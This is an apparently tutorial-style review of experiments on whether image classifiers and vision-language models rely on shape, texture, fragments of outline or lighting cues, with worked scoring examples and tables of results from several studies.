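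The improvement from 28% to 62% came without a change in network design, so the design alone doesn't cause the weakness. The modern recipe uses longer training and pictures with parts erased or replaced by parts of other pictures. This may teach the network to use more cues, or only accustom it to seams and broken contours. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training and test may have affected their results.

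### Whether this refutes texture bias

Geirhos and colleagues had concluded that CNNs classify by local texture rather than global shape. The new results support their view that global shape is unimportant, since a basic ResNet50 lost only 17% of its accuracy when the 3 × 3 shuffle disrupted that shape. But Burgert and colleagues disagree about which local information matters, arguing that the cue-conflict result may have come from reliance on local contours, which the texture sources also contain.

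They found the same pattern beyond the 16 categories, across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which kept an average of 62% of their accuracy after texture filtering and 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Shuffling did more harm than filtering in 88% of the classes. Understandably, exceptions such as corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall depended unusually little on local shape. But filtering reduced accuracy by an average of 38%, nearly twice the loss on the 16 categories. Telling 1,000 classes apart may require more surface detail, and the researchers had chosen most of the photographs for the smaller test because a ResNet50 classified them with high confidence. The smaller test may therefore understate the importance of texture.

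A more serious problem is that the alterations differ in strength. The filter left a texture score of 0.52, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left a shape score of 0.18. Shape still appears about twice as important if each loss of accuracy is divided by the amount of cue removed, which gives 0.20 / 0.48 = 0.42 for texture and 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88 for local shape. However, accuracy need not fall in proportion to the amount removed, and contrast and edge scores do not measure how much information about the category was lost.

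*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) addresses this by comparing alterations that leave the categories about equally separable. It uses Gaussian blur to weaken texture and grid distortion to weaken shape. At matched strengths, all five CNNs tested retained less accuracy under blur than under grid distortion, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape, contrary to Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

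The reply doesn't settle the question either. Blur weakens edges as well as texture, as the shape score of 0.66 in Burgert and colleagues' own check shows. Bending a picture along a grid may leave intact many contours that shuffling would cut. The two studies therefore differ in both what they remove and how much.

A basic ResNet50 depends heavily on local detail and much less on how the large parts of an object fit together. It is still unclear how much of that detail is contour and how much is surface pattern. Tests that remove cues can't overturn the finding that CNNs favour texture in cue-conflict images, because they measure how much a model relies on each cue, not which cue it prefers when two conflict.

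### Scoring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues concentrate on two faults in the counting. The score is a ratio, so it does not show how often a model recognises either cue. The list of permitted labels is also short, so the tester may not record the model's best guess. If a model's first guess for a picture is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but "rabbit" is not a permitted category, the tester records "cat".

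With all ImageNet labels allowed, CNNs named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images on average and the texture in 21%. The short list raised these figures to 20% and 30%. It also raised the shape-bias ratio of a basic ResNet50 from a little under 0.20 to 0.22, but lowered that of one specially trained ResNet50 from 0.90 to 0.74. Using the full list makes comparisons between models fairer but comparisons with people less equal, because people in the original experiment also had only 16 options.

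Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, which contains 6,000 pictures in 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. No picture combines conflicting cues. For the shape classes, the researchers isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours as white lines on black. For the texture classes, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object and rearranged them, so that its outline disappeared. People then removed unclear pictures, although a version without this step led to the same conclusions.

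Each picture gets a score of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct label in the model's full ranking. The average over N pictures, called the mean reciprocal rank, is

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/r

If a model ranks the correct labels for four shape pictures 1st, 2nd, 5th and 100th, its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.43. If it ranks the correct labels for four texture pictures 1st, 1st, 4th and 10th, its texture sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.59. Ordinary accuracy would be 25% and 50%, and would score second place the same as hundredth. Dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities gives a shape preference of 0.42, but the tester still has both original scores.

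People found these pictures much clearer than the cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all raters choose the same label and 0 when their agreement is no better than chance.

| | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| REFINED-BIAS, shape | 99% | 0.98 |
| REFINED-BIAS, texture | 87% | 0.80 |
| Cue-conflict images, shape | 78% | 0.73 |
| Cue-conflict images, texture | 42% | 0.29 |

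The 66 raters of REFINED-BIAS had an easier task than the 22 raters of the cue-conflict images, because they had to name one cue per picture instead of two. Many of the raters were acquaintances of people in the laboratory. The differences are probably too large for these weaknesses to explain fully.

Geirhos and colleagues had abandoned single-cue pictures because their unfamiliar look alone might make CNNs fail. Kim and colleagues reply that CNNs chose the right label from the full list for 46% of their shape pictures and 63% of their texture pictures, far better than CNNs do on cue-conflict images. But unfamiliarity may still lower the scores, particularly for white lines on black.

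The separate scores change the picture of several models:

| Model | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 (sees patches of 9 × 9 pixels) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| AlexNet | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| VGG-16 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ResNet50, strong adversarial training | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
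| CMT-B (mix of CNN and transformer) | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

AlexNet has a higher shape bias than VGG-16 but recognises shape less well. AlexNet's shape bias was 0.26 here and 0.429 in 2018, so the score also varies between versions of a model. Modern training raised the ResNet50's shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.83 but barely changed its shape bias. Burgert and colleagues also found a large improvement with a similar training recipe, on very different pictures.

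Adversarial training adds small, deliberately misleading changes to the training pictures so that the network learns to resist them. The strongest version more than tripled shape bias on cue-conflict images, but the network became worse at recognising each cue on its own. The shape-bias ratio alone would wrongly suggest that the network had become much better at using shape.

The same happens when engineers compress a network by storing its numbers with fewer bits. As Kim and colleagues reduced ResNets from 32 bits per number to 2, shape bias on cue-conflict images rose while ImageNet accuracy fell. On REFINED-BIAS, sensitivity to both shape and texture fell, as expected of a deteriorating network.

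Kim and colleagues also compared 32 ResNet50s that differed only in their training. Those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to recognise both shape and texture better. On cue-conflict images, the more accurate ResNet50s leaned towards texture, whereas across network designs, accuracy was linked with shape. Among CNNs of different designs, those that can combine information from a larger region of the picture were also more sensitive to shape. These are correlations, and the designs differ in other ways too. OpenCLIP models, which had shown no consistent preference on the original images, all favoured shape on REFINED-BIAS.

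This last result depends on what "preference" means. REFINED-BIAS never makes a model choose between cues, and it takes the shape and texture scores from different classes. A model that recognizes hourglasses better than brain coral would therefore appear to prefer shape. The two sensitivity scores are useful on their own, but their ratio doesn't measure which cue a model follows when both are present.

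Kim and colleagues' main evidence for the new test is that shape preference rose after four kinds of training that should encourage the use of shape, and did not change significantly after adversarial training. This supports the test only if the training worked as expected. When they used classes without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four increases was statistically significant. They regard this as a reason to choose distinctive classes, but the results may therefore not extend to objects such as bowls or dogs, whose shape or texture is less distinctive.

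### Choosing a test

The choice depends on what the tester wants to know about the model.

| Question | Test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Which cue wins when shape and texture disagree? | Cue-conflict images, with and without the background texture | Shape and texture answers as shares of all images, plus the ratio |
| Which of two objects does the model treat as more similar, including objects it has no label for? | The three-picture comparison of Tartaglini and colleagues | Share of shape choices, with an untrained network for comparison |
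| How much does accuracy on ordinary photographs depend on a cue? | Cue removal, as in Burgert and colleagues | Retained accuracy at several strengths, with a control for seams and other side effects |
| How well does the model recognise a cue on its own? | REFINED-BIAS, from Kim and colleagues | Separate shape and texture sensitivities, and the classes used |

Someone choosing a model for photographs with unreliable surface detail, such as blurred security footage, should start with cue-removal tests that use the blur the camera actually produces. A cue-conflict score is more relevant if objects may carry misleading patterns, such as a car painted with leopard spots. Neither test requires the model to use an object's whole outline. The contour drawings in REFINED-BIAS don't either, because they also include the small parts inside the outline, and a model could recognise a clock from its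 hands alone.

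## Testing for whole shape rather than fragments of outline

A hammer's claw or a flamingo's beak may be enough to identify the object, so a model that has learned such fragments can pass most shape tests without using the arrangement of the parts. Vision scientists call recognition from this arrangement configural processing.

A tester separates the two abilities by changing either the fragments of outline or their arrangement and leaving the other alone. A model that depends on fragments should still recognise an object whose parts are in the wrong places, but fail when the tester adds small teeth along its outline. A viewer who depends on the whole shape should recognise the object with the toothed outline, but fail when its parts are rearranged.

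### Silhouettes and outlines

A silhouette contains both the whole shape and the fragments of its outline, so a network that names silhouettes correctly may be using either. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) argued in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* that networks trained on photographs develop a human-like sensitivity to shape. Their networks named about 40% of silhouettes correctly, which would be hard to do without some information about shape.

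Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tried to find out what that information was. They tested AlexNet and VGG-19, a CNN with 19 layers, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. VGG-19 was correct on 20 of 40 black silhouettes and AlexNet on 15. VGG-19's score fell to nine when the figures were red on white, and to seven when they were white on black. One answer for a red cannon was "fire engine". Changing the colours doesn't alter the outline, so a network that had extracted the outline should have done better.

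VGG-19 did even worse on line drawings, recognising three of the same 40 objects from their outlines alone and two of another 40 outline drawings. It gave "envelope" as its first or second guess for 14 of those drawings, probably because many envelopes in its training photographs were white with thin black marks. It also recognised only two of 20 glass figurines in photographs. One of the two was a grand piano, but VGG-19 failed on five other glass pianos with much the same overall shape.

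Baker and colleagues point out that such failures don't prove that a network lacks information about shape, since something else may outweigh that information. They call this the latency problem. But the specific wrong answers led them to suspect that the networks were matching pieces of contour. VGG-19 ranked "warplane" and "airliner" above "great white shark" for the glass shark, whose fins resemble wings, and it labelled a bear drawn with straight edges as a warplane or a stretcher.

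### Rearranged parts and sawtooth edges

To test this, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version they rearranged the parts but kept most of the contours within each part. In the other they left the parts in place and cut small teeth into the outline.

VGG-19 still had the right label among its top five for every rearranged object but one of the six, the shirt, for which it gave "sweatshirt". When the objects had sawtooth edges, it failed on all six, and the correct label ranked 96th on average. Its guesses often included poodles and other curly-haired dogs.

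People showed the reverse pattern. Ten students saw each silhouette for one second and wrote down what it was. They correctly named 23% of the rearranged objects, or 37% with unlimited time. Another ten students named 92% of the sawtooth objects after one second.

The contrast is large, but six pictures is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen them because VGG-19 already recognised them. Besides removing fragments of outline, the sawtooth edges add a misleading cue that resembles curly fur, so a network with some grasp of the whole shape might still answer "poodle". The human score for rearranged objects may be too low, since every participant remarked that these were not real examples of the object, and some may have recognised the parts but been unwilling to write down the name. A tester repeating the experiment could give people and models the same list of names and use several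 kinds of rough edge.

### A network that can only use fragments

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, which cannot use how an object's parts are arranged. Their accuracy therefore measures how well images can be classified from fragments alone.

To build a BagNet, they replaced many of the 3 × 3 filters in a ResNet50 with 1 × 1 filters. This stops the view of each unit from growing as the layers stack up, and no unit in the last layer sees more than a small patch of 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The network computes how strongly each patch supports each class, and averages over the patches:

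evidence for class c = (1/P) × Σ_p s_c(p)

Here P is the number of patches and s_c(p) is the support that patch p gives to class c. The formula has no term for a patch's position, so five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for "bicycle" than an ordinary bicycle would.

With patches 17 pixels wide, a BagNet had the right label among its top five for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about as often as AlexNet. Its most influential patches show that it recognised flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by their lettering. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Using the fingers is clearly a shortcut, though a beak is part of the bird's shape.

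Brendel and Bethge also checked whether ordinary CNNs add up evidence from separate places in the same way. If they do, and hiding a wheel lowers the evidence for "bicycle" by 3 while hiding the saddle lowers it by 1, hiding both should lower it by 4. They covered squares spaced across each photograph, first one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, the sum of the separate drops in evidence closely tracked the drop from covering all the squares once the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. VGG-16 also still classified 79.4% of photographs correctly, down from 90.1%, after a texture-synthesis program had scrambled them while preserving their local statistics.

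Deeper and more accurate networks departed further from simple addition, so VGG-16's behaviour is a poor guide to that of newer models. Newer models need a test that they cannot pass by using fragments alone.

### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), by Doshi and colleagues, provides such a test. Each item is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 squares. For example, the squares might show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

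A diffusion model can generate a set of squares that forms a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the current picture with a prompt for a wolf, and the noise in the rearranged picture with a prompt for an elephant. The program puts the squares of the second estimate back in their original order, adds the two estimates and uses the result to remove some of the noise.

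There are 72 pairs covering nine kinds of animal. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which the model names both pictures correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures right / all pairs

Random guessing would get both pictures right in 1/9 × 1/9 of the pairs, or 1.2%. Requiring both answers to be right matters because a model that ignores arrangement gives the same answer to both pictures. Such a model could name half of all the pictures correctly and still score 0.

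| Model | ImageNet accuracy (first guess) | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 41.4% | 2.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 55.1% | 1.4% |
| BagNet-33 | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images and captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

An ordinary ResNet50 scored 16.7%. The best of the 86 models scored close to people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. The two ViT-B/16 models have almost the same ImageNet accuracy but differ by 54 points on the anagrams, so accuracy on photographs hardly predicts this ability. With only 72 pairs, the 95% margin around a mid-range score is about ±12 points, too wide to rank models with similar scores.

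Shape bias doesn't predict the anagram score well either. The correlation across models was 0.64, so shape bias accounts for about 41% of the variation in the anagram score. Three methods that raise shape bias, including training on stylised pictures and adversarial training, had little or no effect on the anagram score. The anagram score predicted how well a model tolerates noise better than shape bias did (a correlation of 0.81, against 0.62), and also how far the model relies on the object instead of the background (0.76 against 0.32).

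A model could still score well by using the seams between squares. The two pictures share the same squares but not the same seams, and a new piece of contour may form where two squares meet. Doshi and colleagues use BagNets to rule out such clues up to 33 pixels across, since a BagNet can see the seams and still scores near chance. However, the squares are 64 pixels wide, so a wolf's head spread over two or three of them would be too large for a BagNet but would still be only part of the wolf. A high score therefore shows that a model combines information across squares, but the model may not be using the whole animal.

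The researchers also limited which patches could exchange information in a given layer of two of the transformers. When each patch of DINOv2 could draw only on neighbours one or two patches away, the anagram score collapsed, most of all in the middle layers. The score hardly changed when each patch could draw only on patches further away. The label-trained ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches. But "distant" patches can still be within the same puzzle square, because a DINOv2 patch is 14 pixels wide and two patches cover less than half of one square.

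Comparing the models' internal representations gives clearer evidence. In ResNet50, the representations of two pictures made of the same squares were more alike than those of two pictures of the same animal, right up to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, another model trained on images and captions, pictures of the same animal became more alike than pictures made of the same squares after the middle layers, and by the end of the network, sharing squares had no effect on similarity.

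The low scores may partly reflect the style of the pictures, which imitate black paint on a grey background. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, while captioned images from the web probably include far more paintings. This may account for part of the lead that models trained on web images have over networks trained only on ImageNet.

### Conflict and suppression on the same small pictures

Burgert and colleagues concluded from their suppression tests that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture. *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, disputes this and argues that much of the apparent evidence that CNNs use shape is really evidence that they use fragments of outline. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, his presentation of the paper, Kayyam (2026) objects that Burgert and colleagues' filters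 leave some of each cue behind, and that the texture in the original cue-conflict images spreads over the background.

His own pictures are as simple as he could make them. Each is 28 × 28 pixels and shows either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position. During training the shape and the texture always go together, so a network can learn the task from either. Kayyam trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 of these pictures and tested them in four ways:

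- The shape and texture match, as in training.
- They conflict, as in a striped circle.
- Texture fills the whole picture and there is no object.
- The object has its shape but no informative texture.

All the networks were nearly perfect when the cues matched. When the cues conflicted, the networks followed texture, and they did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Removing a cue and setting cues against each other therefore both showed a reliance on texture, which suggests that the choice of method doesn't necessarily cause the disagreement in the literature.

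Neither side finds that CNNs depend mainly on the overall arrangement, so they agree more than their papers' titles suggest. They disagree partly about whether a fragment of contour counts as shape, and partly about a factual question, whether texture matters more than those fragments. In Burgert and colleagues' photographs, breaking up local contours hurt performance far more than filtering the texture. In Kayyam's pictures, the networks followed the texture even though a single corner is enough to distinguish a square from a circle.

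That corner also weakens his argument about global shape, because a network could pass the shape-only test by detecting corners without using the whole shape. A stricter test would build both shapes from the same pieces in different arrangements, as the anagrams do, and give each arrangement its own texture.

The pictures also make texture easy to learn. Stripes cover the entire object, while a square has only four corners, and in the texture-only test the pattern covers even more of the picture than it did in training. Whoever designs both cues determines, perhaps unintentionally, how much easier one is to learn than the other. Kayyam found the same preference with textured versions of two standard sets of small pictures, handwritten digits and clothing, but these are also very different from photographs.

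Kayyam recommends putting texture only on the object, as Baker and colleagues did in 2018. For networks trained on photographs, this design doesn't reliably favour texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that masking the background of the cue-conflict images raised a ResNet50's shape bias from 21.4% to 66.3%. Shrinking the masked object to half its size raised it to 87.7%, though the network then chose the shape's or the texture's category in only 57% of images. On Baker and colleagues' 40 textured silhouettes, VGG-19 gave the texture's label the higher probability for 23 and the shape's label for 17. It favoured shape for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only three of the 20 animals, perhaps because the outlines of manufactured objects, such as a trombone, have more distinctive fragments than those of animals, such as a camel.

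Kayyam's result is good evidence that a small CNN will learn texture before shape when both are available and texture covers more of the picture, but weak evidence about what a large CNN uses in a photograph. He also attributes the preference to the design of CNNs. Testing that explanation would require different experiments.

### Shapes made of scenery, and plain polygons

VLMs allow a different kind of test, because they can describe a picture's shape and its other contents separately. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) used an image generator to create scenes, such as an ocean or a medieval village, whose elements together form the shape of an object, a logo or an icon. Every detail belongs to the scene, so the shape is visible only in how the details are arranged.

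The researchers used only shapes that the VLM could already name as plain black-and-white figures. They checked each answer separately for the name of the shape and the name of the scene, so a model could get full marks for both. Most VLMs named 10% to 30% of the shapes, and nearly all were better at naming the scene. Showing them a few solved examples didn't help consistently. Human annotators named 96% to 97% of the shapes, but they had seen instructions and worked examples, and the researchers warn against comparing these scores directly with the models'.

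The missing answers could come from the language model, which may mention the village and leave out the shape. In a separate experiment on whether CLIP can learn to recognise the shapes in new kinds of scene, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of CLIP's image encoder. It scored only 22.4% on the new scenes, with 16 shapes to choose from. This suggests that much of the information about shape is already missing from the encoder's output or hard to extract from it. A tester might also shrink the pictures, which removes the village but keeps the shape. If the score rises sharply, the model can recognise the shape, but the detail in the full-size picture normally interferes.

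Plain polygons have no scenery or texture for a model to use in place of shape. A fragment of the outline is also almost useless for identifying them. Regular hexagons, heptagons and octagons have corners of 120, 128.6 and 135 degrees, so telling them apart from one corner would take a very precise measurement. Counting the corners requires following the whole outline.

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025), in *Forgotten Polygons*, gave 13 VLMs 2,000 pictures of regular polygons and asked for the name of each shape and the number of its sides. These are the results for five of them, with the score for naming before the score for counting:

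| Model | Triangle | Pentagon | Heptagon | Octagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 92% / 58% | 49% / 71% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100% / 98% | 87% / 85% | 0.1% / 10% | 69% / 78% |
| Molmo | 100% / 100% | 47% / 7% | 55% / 51% | 87% / 94% |
| Janus-Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0.6% / 4% | 65% / 77% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 100% / 100% | 54% / 72% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 99% |

The language models inside these systems all gave the correct number of sides for each named polygon, so the errors began earlier. In the output of LLaVA-OneVision's image encoder, 99% of a triangle's nearest neighbours were other triangles, but only 41% of a heptagon's were heptagons. Scores for single shapes can mislead, because a model that calls every heptagon an octagon loses no accuracy on octagons. Testers should therefore also check which wrong names a model gives.

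GPT-4o named heptagons correctly more often than it counted their sides correctly, which suggests that it had learned to recognise heptagons without counting their sides. On irregular polygons, which it could not have memorised, it counted the sides correctly 7% of the time. This rose to 93% when Rudman and colleagues labelled the corners and told it to use the labels. The labels are useful in practice, but they turn the task into reading letters, so the higher score is no evidence that GPT-4o saw the shape better.

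All these VLMs date from early 2025 or before, and the companies behind the commercial ones have since replaced them. The scores are out of date, but the same pictures can be used to test any newer model.

### Shape inside the outline

A face seen from the front and a face-shaped board have the same outline. They differ inside it, in the contours of the nose and lips, the shading, and the attached shadows, which are the dark areas where a surface turns away from the light. An attached shadow is on the object's own surface, while a cast shadow falls on something else.

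This kind of shape matters most when an object turns, because its outline may change completely. Eppel (2024), in *Do large language vision models understand 3D shapes?*, rendered thousands of objects from 3D models and asked VLMs which of three pictures showed the same shape as a fourth. Guessing would give 33%. GPT-4o scored 97% when the object turned but kept its surface, and 96% when the surface changed but the object kept its orientation. It could have matched the surface pattern in the first case and the outline in the second, without recognising the 3D shape. When both orientation and surface changed, its score fell to 85%, while people scored 98%. The scores of five other VLMs also fell. Changing the background and lighting as well lowered GPT-4o's score only to 82%.

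Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, tested how shading affects recognition. They rendered 120,000 pictures of objects from many viewpoints, gave each object the texture of another, and made versions with and without shading and attached shadows. People were much better than any of the networks at naming the shape. The gap was widest when the outline was the only cue to shape and narrowed when the picture included shading, so tests that use flat cut-outs may overstate how strongly networks favour texture.

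Shading helped people mainly with objects seen from unusual angles, where the outline is least informative, but it helped networks most with objects seen from the usual angle. The researchers argue that people use shading to work out an object's 3D structure, while networks use it as another surface pattern. For example, a network could learn that a mug seen from the side usually has a bright band down the middle without computing that the mug is round.

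This is plausible, but ceiling and floor effects in the scores could produce the same result. People may already recognise nearly everything from the usual angle, which leaves little for shading to improve. Networks may do so badly at unusual angles that shading can't help. Comparing people and networks at viewpoints where they start with similar accuracy would reduce this problem. Moving the light would test the explanation more directly, since it changes the shading on the mug but not its structure.

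## Changing the light while the object stays the same

A lighting sweep shows a model the same object from the same viewpoint under many lights. If a network recognises mugs by a band of shading, its answer may change when the light moves.

### Running a sweep

The tester loads a 3D model of the object into a rendering program and fixes the object's position, its surface, the background and the camera. One light serves as the reference, usually a white lamp near the camera. The tester then changes one property of the light at a time:

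- direction, by moving the lamp around the object in equal steps
- intensity, by halving and doubling the lamp's strength
- colour, from the orange of a household bulb to the blue of open shade
- number of sources, by adding lamps and dimming each one so that the total stays the same

For each image the tester records whether the label is correct and whether it differs from the label under the reference light. A difference counts as a flip:

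flip rate = images whose label differs from the reference label / all images in the sweep

Suppose a tester renders four objects under a reference light and then under eight other directions, 45 degrees apart.

| Object | Label under the reference light | Correct labels in the sweep | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | mug | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Kettle | kettle | 7 of 8 | 1 |
| Shoe | shoe | 6 of 8 | 2 |
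| Hammer | hatchet | 2 of 8 | 2 |

The flip rate in the sweep is 5/32, or 16%, and two of the three objects that the model got right under the reference light fail under at least one other. Average accuracy falls only from 3/4, or 75%, under the reference light to 23/32, or 72%, in the sweep. It understates the effect of the light because both of the hammer's flips turn a wrong answer into a right one, which offsets two of the other three flips.

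The share of objects that fail at least once also depends on how many lights the tester tries. If each light had an independent 5% chance of causing an error, 34% of objects would fail at least once in a sweep of eight lights and 99% in a sweep of 100. The real share rises more slowly because neighbouring lights produce similar images, but the tester should still report the number of lights. With a VLM, the tester should also ask about the reference image several times, since the model may give different answers to the same image.

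### Choosing the images and avoiding confounds

A renderer gives exact control over the light and can produce thousands of images overnight. Photographs are undoubtedly realistic, but someone has to move the lamps and turn off the camera's automatic exposure and colour correction, which would otherwise partly undo each change.

A tester can sample lighting conditions at random or on a grid to estimate how often a model fails, or search for lighting that makes it fail. Searching is a more efficient way to find rare failures, but the share of objects for which the search finds a failure is not the model's error rate in ordinary use.

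A lamp behind the object may leave little more than a silhouette, and a very strong one may turn pale surfaces completely white. A model that fails on such images may simply lack the information it needs. Testers can reduce this problem by showing the same images to people and dropping any in which they can't name the object. Changing the light's direction can also darken the image. Darkening the reference image to the same average brightness helps to separate the two effects.

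A classifier trained on photographs may fail on a render because the render looks artificial. The tester should first check accuracy on renders with ordinary views and lighting, or train the classifier on renders. If the camera moves with the lamp, the tester can't tell which one changed the prediction. Moving the lamp also moves the object's cast shadow, so a plain background without a floor gives a cleaner test.

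### Failures under familiar light

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) drew the training and test images from the same ranges of lights and viewpoints. This ruled out the possibility that a model failed under some lights only because its training images contained nothing like them.

The dataset contained 40 3D models in each of 11 categories, with 1,000 rendered images of each model. Every scene had one to four lamps with random positions, aims, sizes and colours, and a random camera. All objects had the same plain material and background, so neither texture nor scenery could indicate the category. On new images of the same objects, a ResNet18 was correct 75% of the time and a vision transformer 58%. The errors were spread across the whole range of lights and viewpoints, with no obvious group of difficult ones.

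The researchers then searched for failures near images that a network had classified correctly. Their program made several slightly different versions of the scene and kept those in which the network gave the right category the lowest probability. It then made new versions similar to these, repeating this until the network made a mistake, up to 15 times. One search changed only the lights and another changed only the camera, and both stayed within the ranges used in training.

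| Network | Search over light found a failure | Search over camera found a failure |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 42% | 71% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 36% | 58% |
| Anti-aliased CNN | 40% | 45% |
| Shift-invariant CNN | 25% | 53% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 65% | 85% |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 51% | 85% |
| DeiT, distilled | 55% | 86% |

The designs of the anti-aliased and shift-invariant CNNs make them less sensitive to an object's position in the picture. For the basic ResNet18, the average change that caused a failure was 6.5% of the available range for lighting and 1.8% for camera position. Lighting failures were less common and required a larger change, although percentages of the two ranges aren't directly comparable.

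Each rate is the average of ten repeats, each with 20 starting images. If the repeats used new images, the 95% margin of error for a rate of 42% is about ±7 points. If they used the same 20, it is about ±22. Small differences between networks could therefore be due to chance, but changing the camera hurt performance more than changing the light in all seven networks.

These rates may not apply to more accurate classifiers, because a network that misclassifies a quarter of new images probably has errors close to many of its correct answers. Madan and colleagues found failures near almost every correctly classified point for networks with more than 99% accuracy, but those networks classified artificial lists of numbers, and some became robust with enough training data.

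The researchers suggest that a network's boundary between categories differs slightly from the true one, and that when a scene has many variables, most images are close to some boundary. They confirmed this in the artificial data by plotting the boundary. They couldn't plot it for the rendered objects, so the lighting failures are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. Too little training data may also be the cause, since 1,000 images per object is a small sample of scenes with up to 54 adjustable numbers.

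### Odd poses and three levels of brightness

An earlier experiment seems to show that lighting has little effect. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Inception-v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, on 30 detailed 3D models of objects found around traffic, such as a school bus, a park bench and an umbrella. Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83% of the renders in common upright views, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs, so the artificial look of the renders was not a serious problem.

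The researchers then randomly turned and moved each object a million times under each of three lighting settings (bright, medium and dark). The median accuracy across the 30 objects fell to 3.09%. For each object, they also calculated the largest difference in accuracy between any two lighting settings. The median of these differences was only 2.29 percentage points.

These 2.29 points can't show that the network handles changes in lighting well, because random poses had already reduced its accuracy to almost zero. The network classified the jeep correctly in 0.29% of its images across the three settings, so accuracy on the jeep could not have differed by more than 0.9 points between them. An object with accuracies of 4.3%, 2.9% and 2.0% would have a difference of only 2.3 points, even though its best accuracy was more than twice its worst. The wrong labels also changed with the lighting.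 When the researchers combined the 50 most frequent labels from each setting, a median of 47% of the combined list appeared under all three.

The range of lights was narrow too. The main lamp always pointed straight down and was always white, and an ambient light, which reaches every surface equally, was stronger than the lamp in all three settings. With the ambient light added, the formula for a matte surface becomes

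brightness = reflectance × (ambient + lamp × max(0, n·l))

In the medium setting, the ambient light was 1.0 and the lamp 0.4, so a surface facing the lamp was 1.4 times as bright as one facing away. The dark setting halved both values, so the ratio stayed at 1.4. If the renderer added the two values this way, the dark images were the medium images at half the brightness. The bright setting raised the ratio only to 1.75.

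Alcorn and colleagues measured how brightness changes average accuracy in mostly unrecognisable poses. Madan and colleagues started with images that a network had recognised, then varied the light's direction and colour to look for a setting that would make it fail. The networks were also trained differently, one on photographs and the others on renders of every pose. Both results can be true. In the worked example, average accuracy fell by three points even though two of three objects failed under some light.

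They also agree that changing the viewpoint harms recognition more than changing the light does. In another test, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network had recognised and changed the rotation about one axis to a random value. The median failure rate was between 69% and 83%, depending on the axis. A fair comparison would start from the common upright views, where accuracy was 83%, and randomise the light in the same way.

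### Colour casts from the camera

Light also changes the colour of everything it falls on. A digital camera compensates by estimating the colour of the light and removing it, which is called white balance. The formula for a matte surface applies separately to the red, green and blue channels. Suppose a white sheet reflects 0.9 of every colour and faces a warm bulb with strengths of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 in those channels. The sheet produces values of 0.90, 0.72 and 0.45. Dividing by the bulb's strengths gives 0.90 in all three channels, and the sheet looks white. If the camera assumes white daylight instead, the sheet stays orange.

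People tend to delete photographs with strong colour casts, so collections from the web contain few of them. *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (Afifi and Brown, 2019) examined how such casts affect classifiers trained on these collections. A simple tint doesn't accurately reproduce a white-balance error, because cameras adjust colour further after white balance. The researchers therefore used 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each with ten other versions made with five white-balance settings and two styles of colour processing. To alter a new photograph, their program found the 25 of these photographs with the most similar colours and blended their colour changes.

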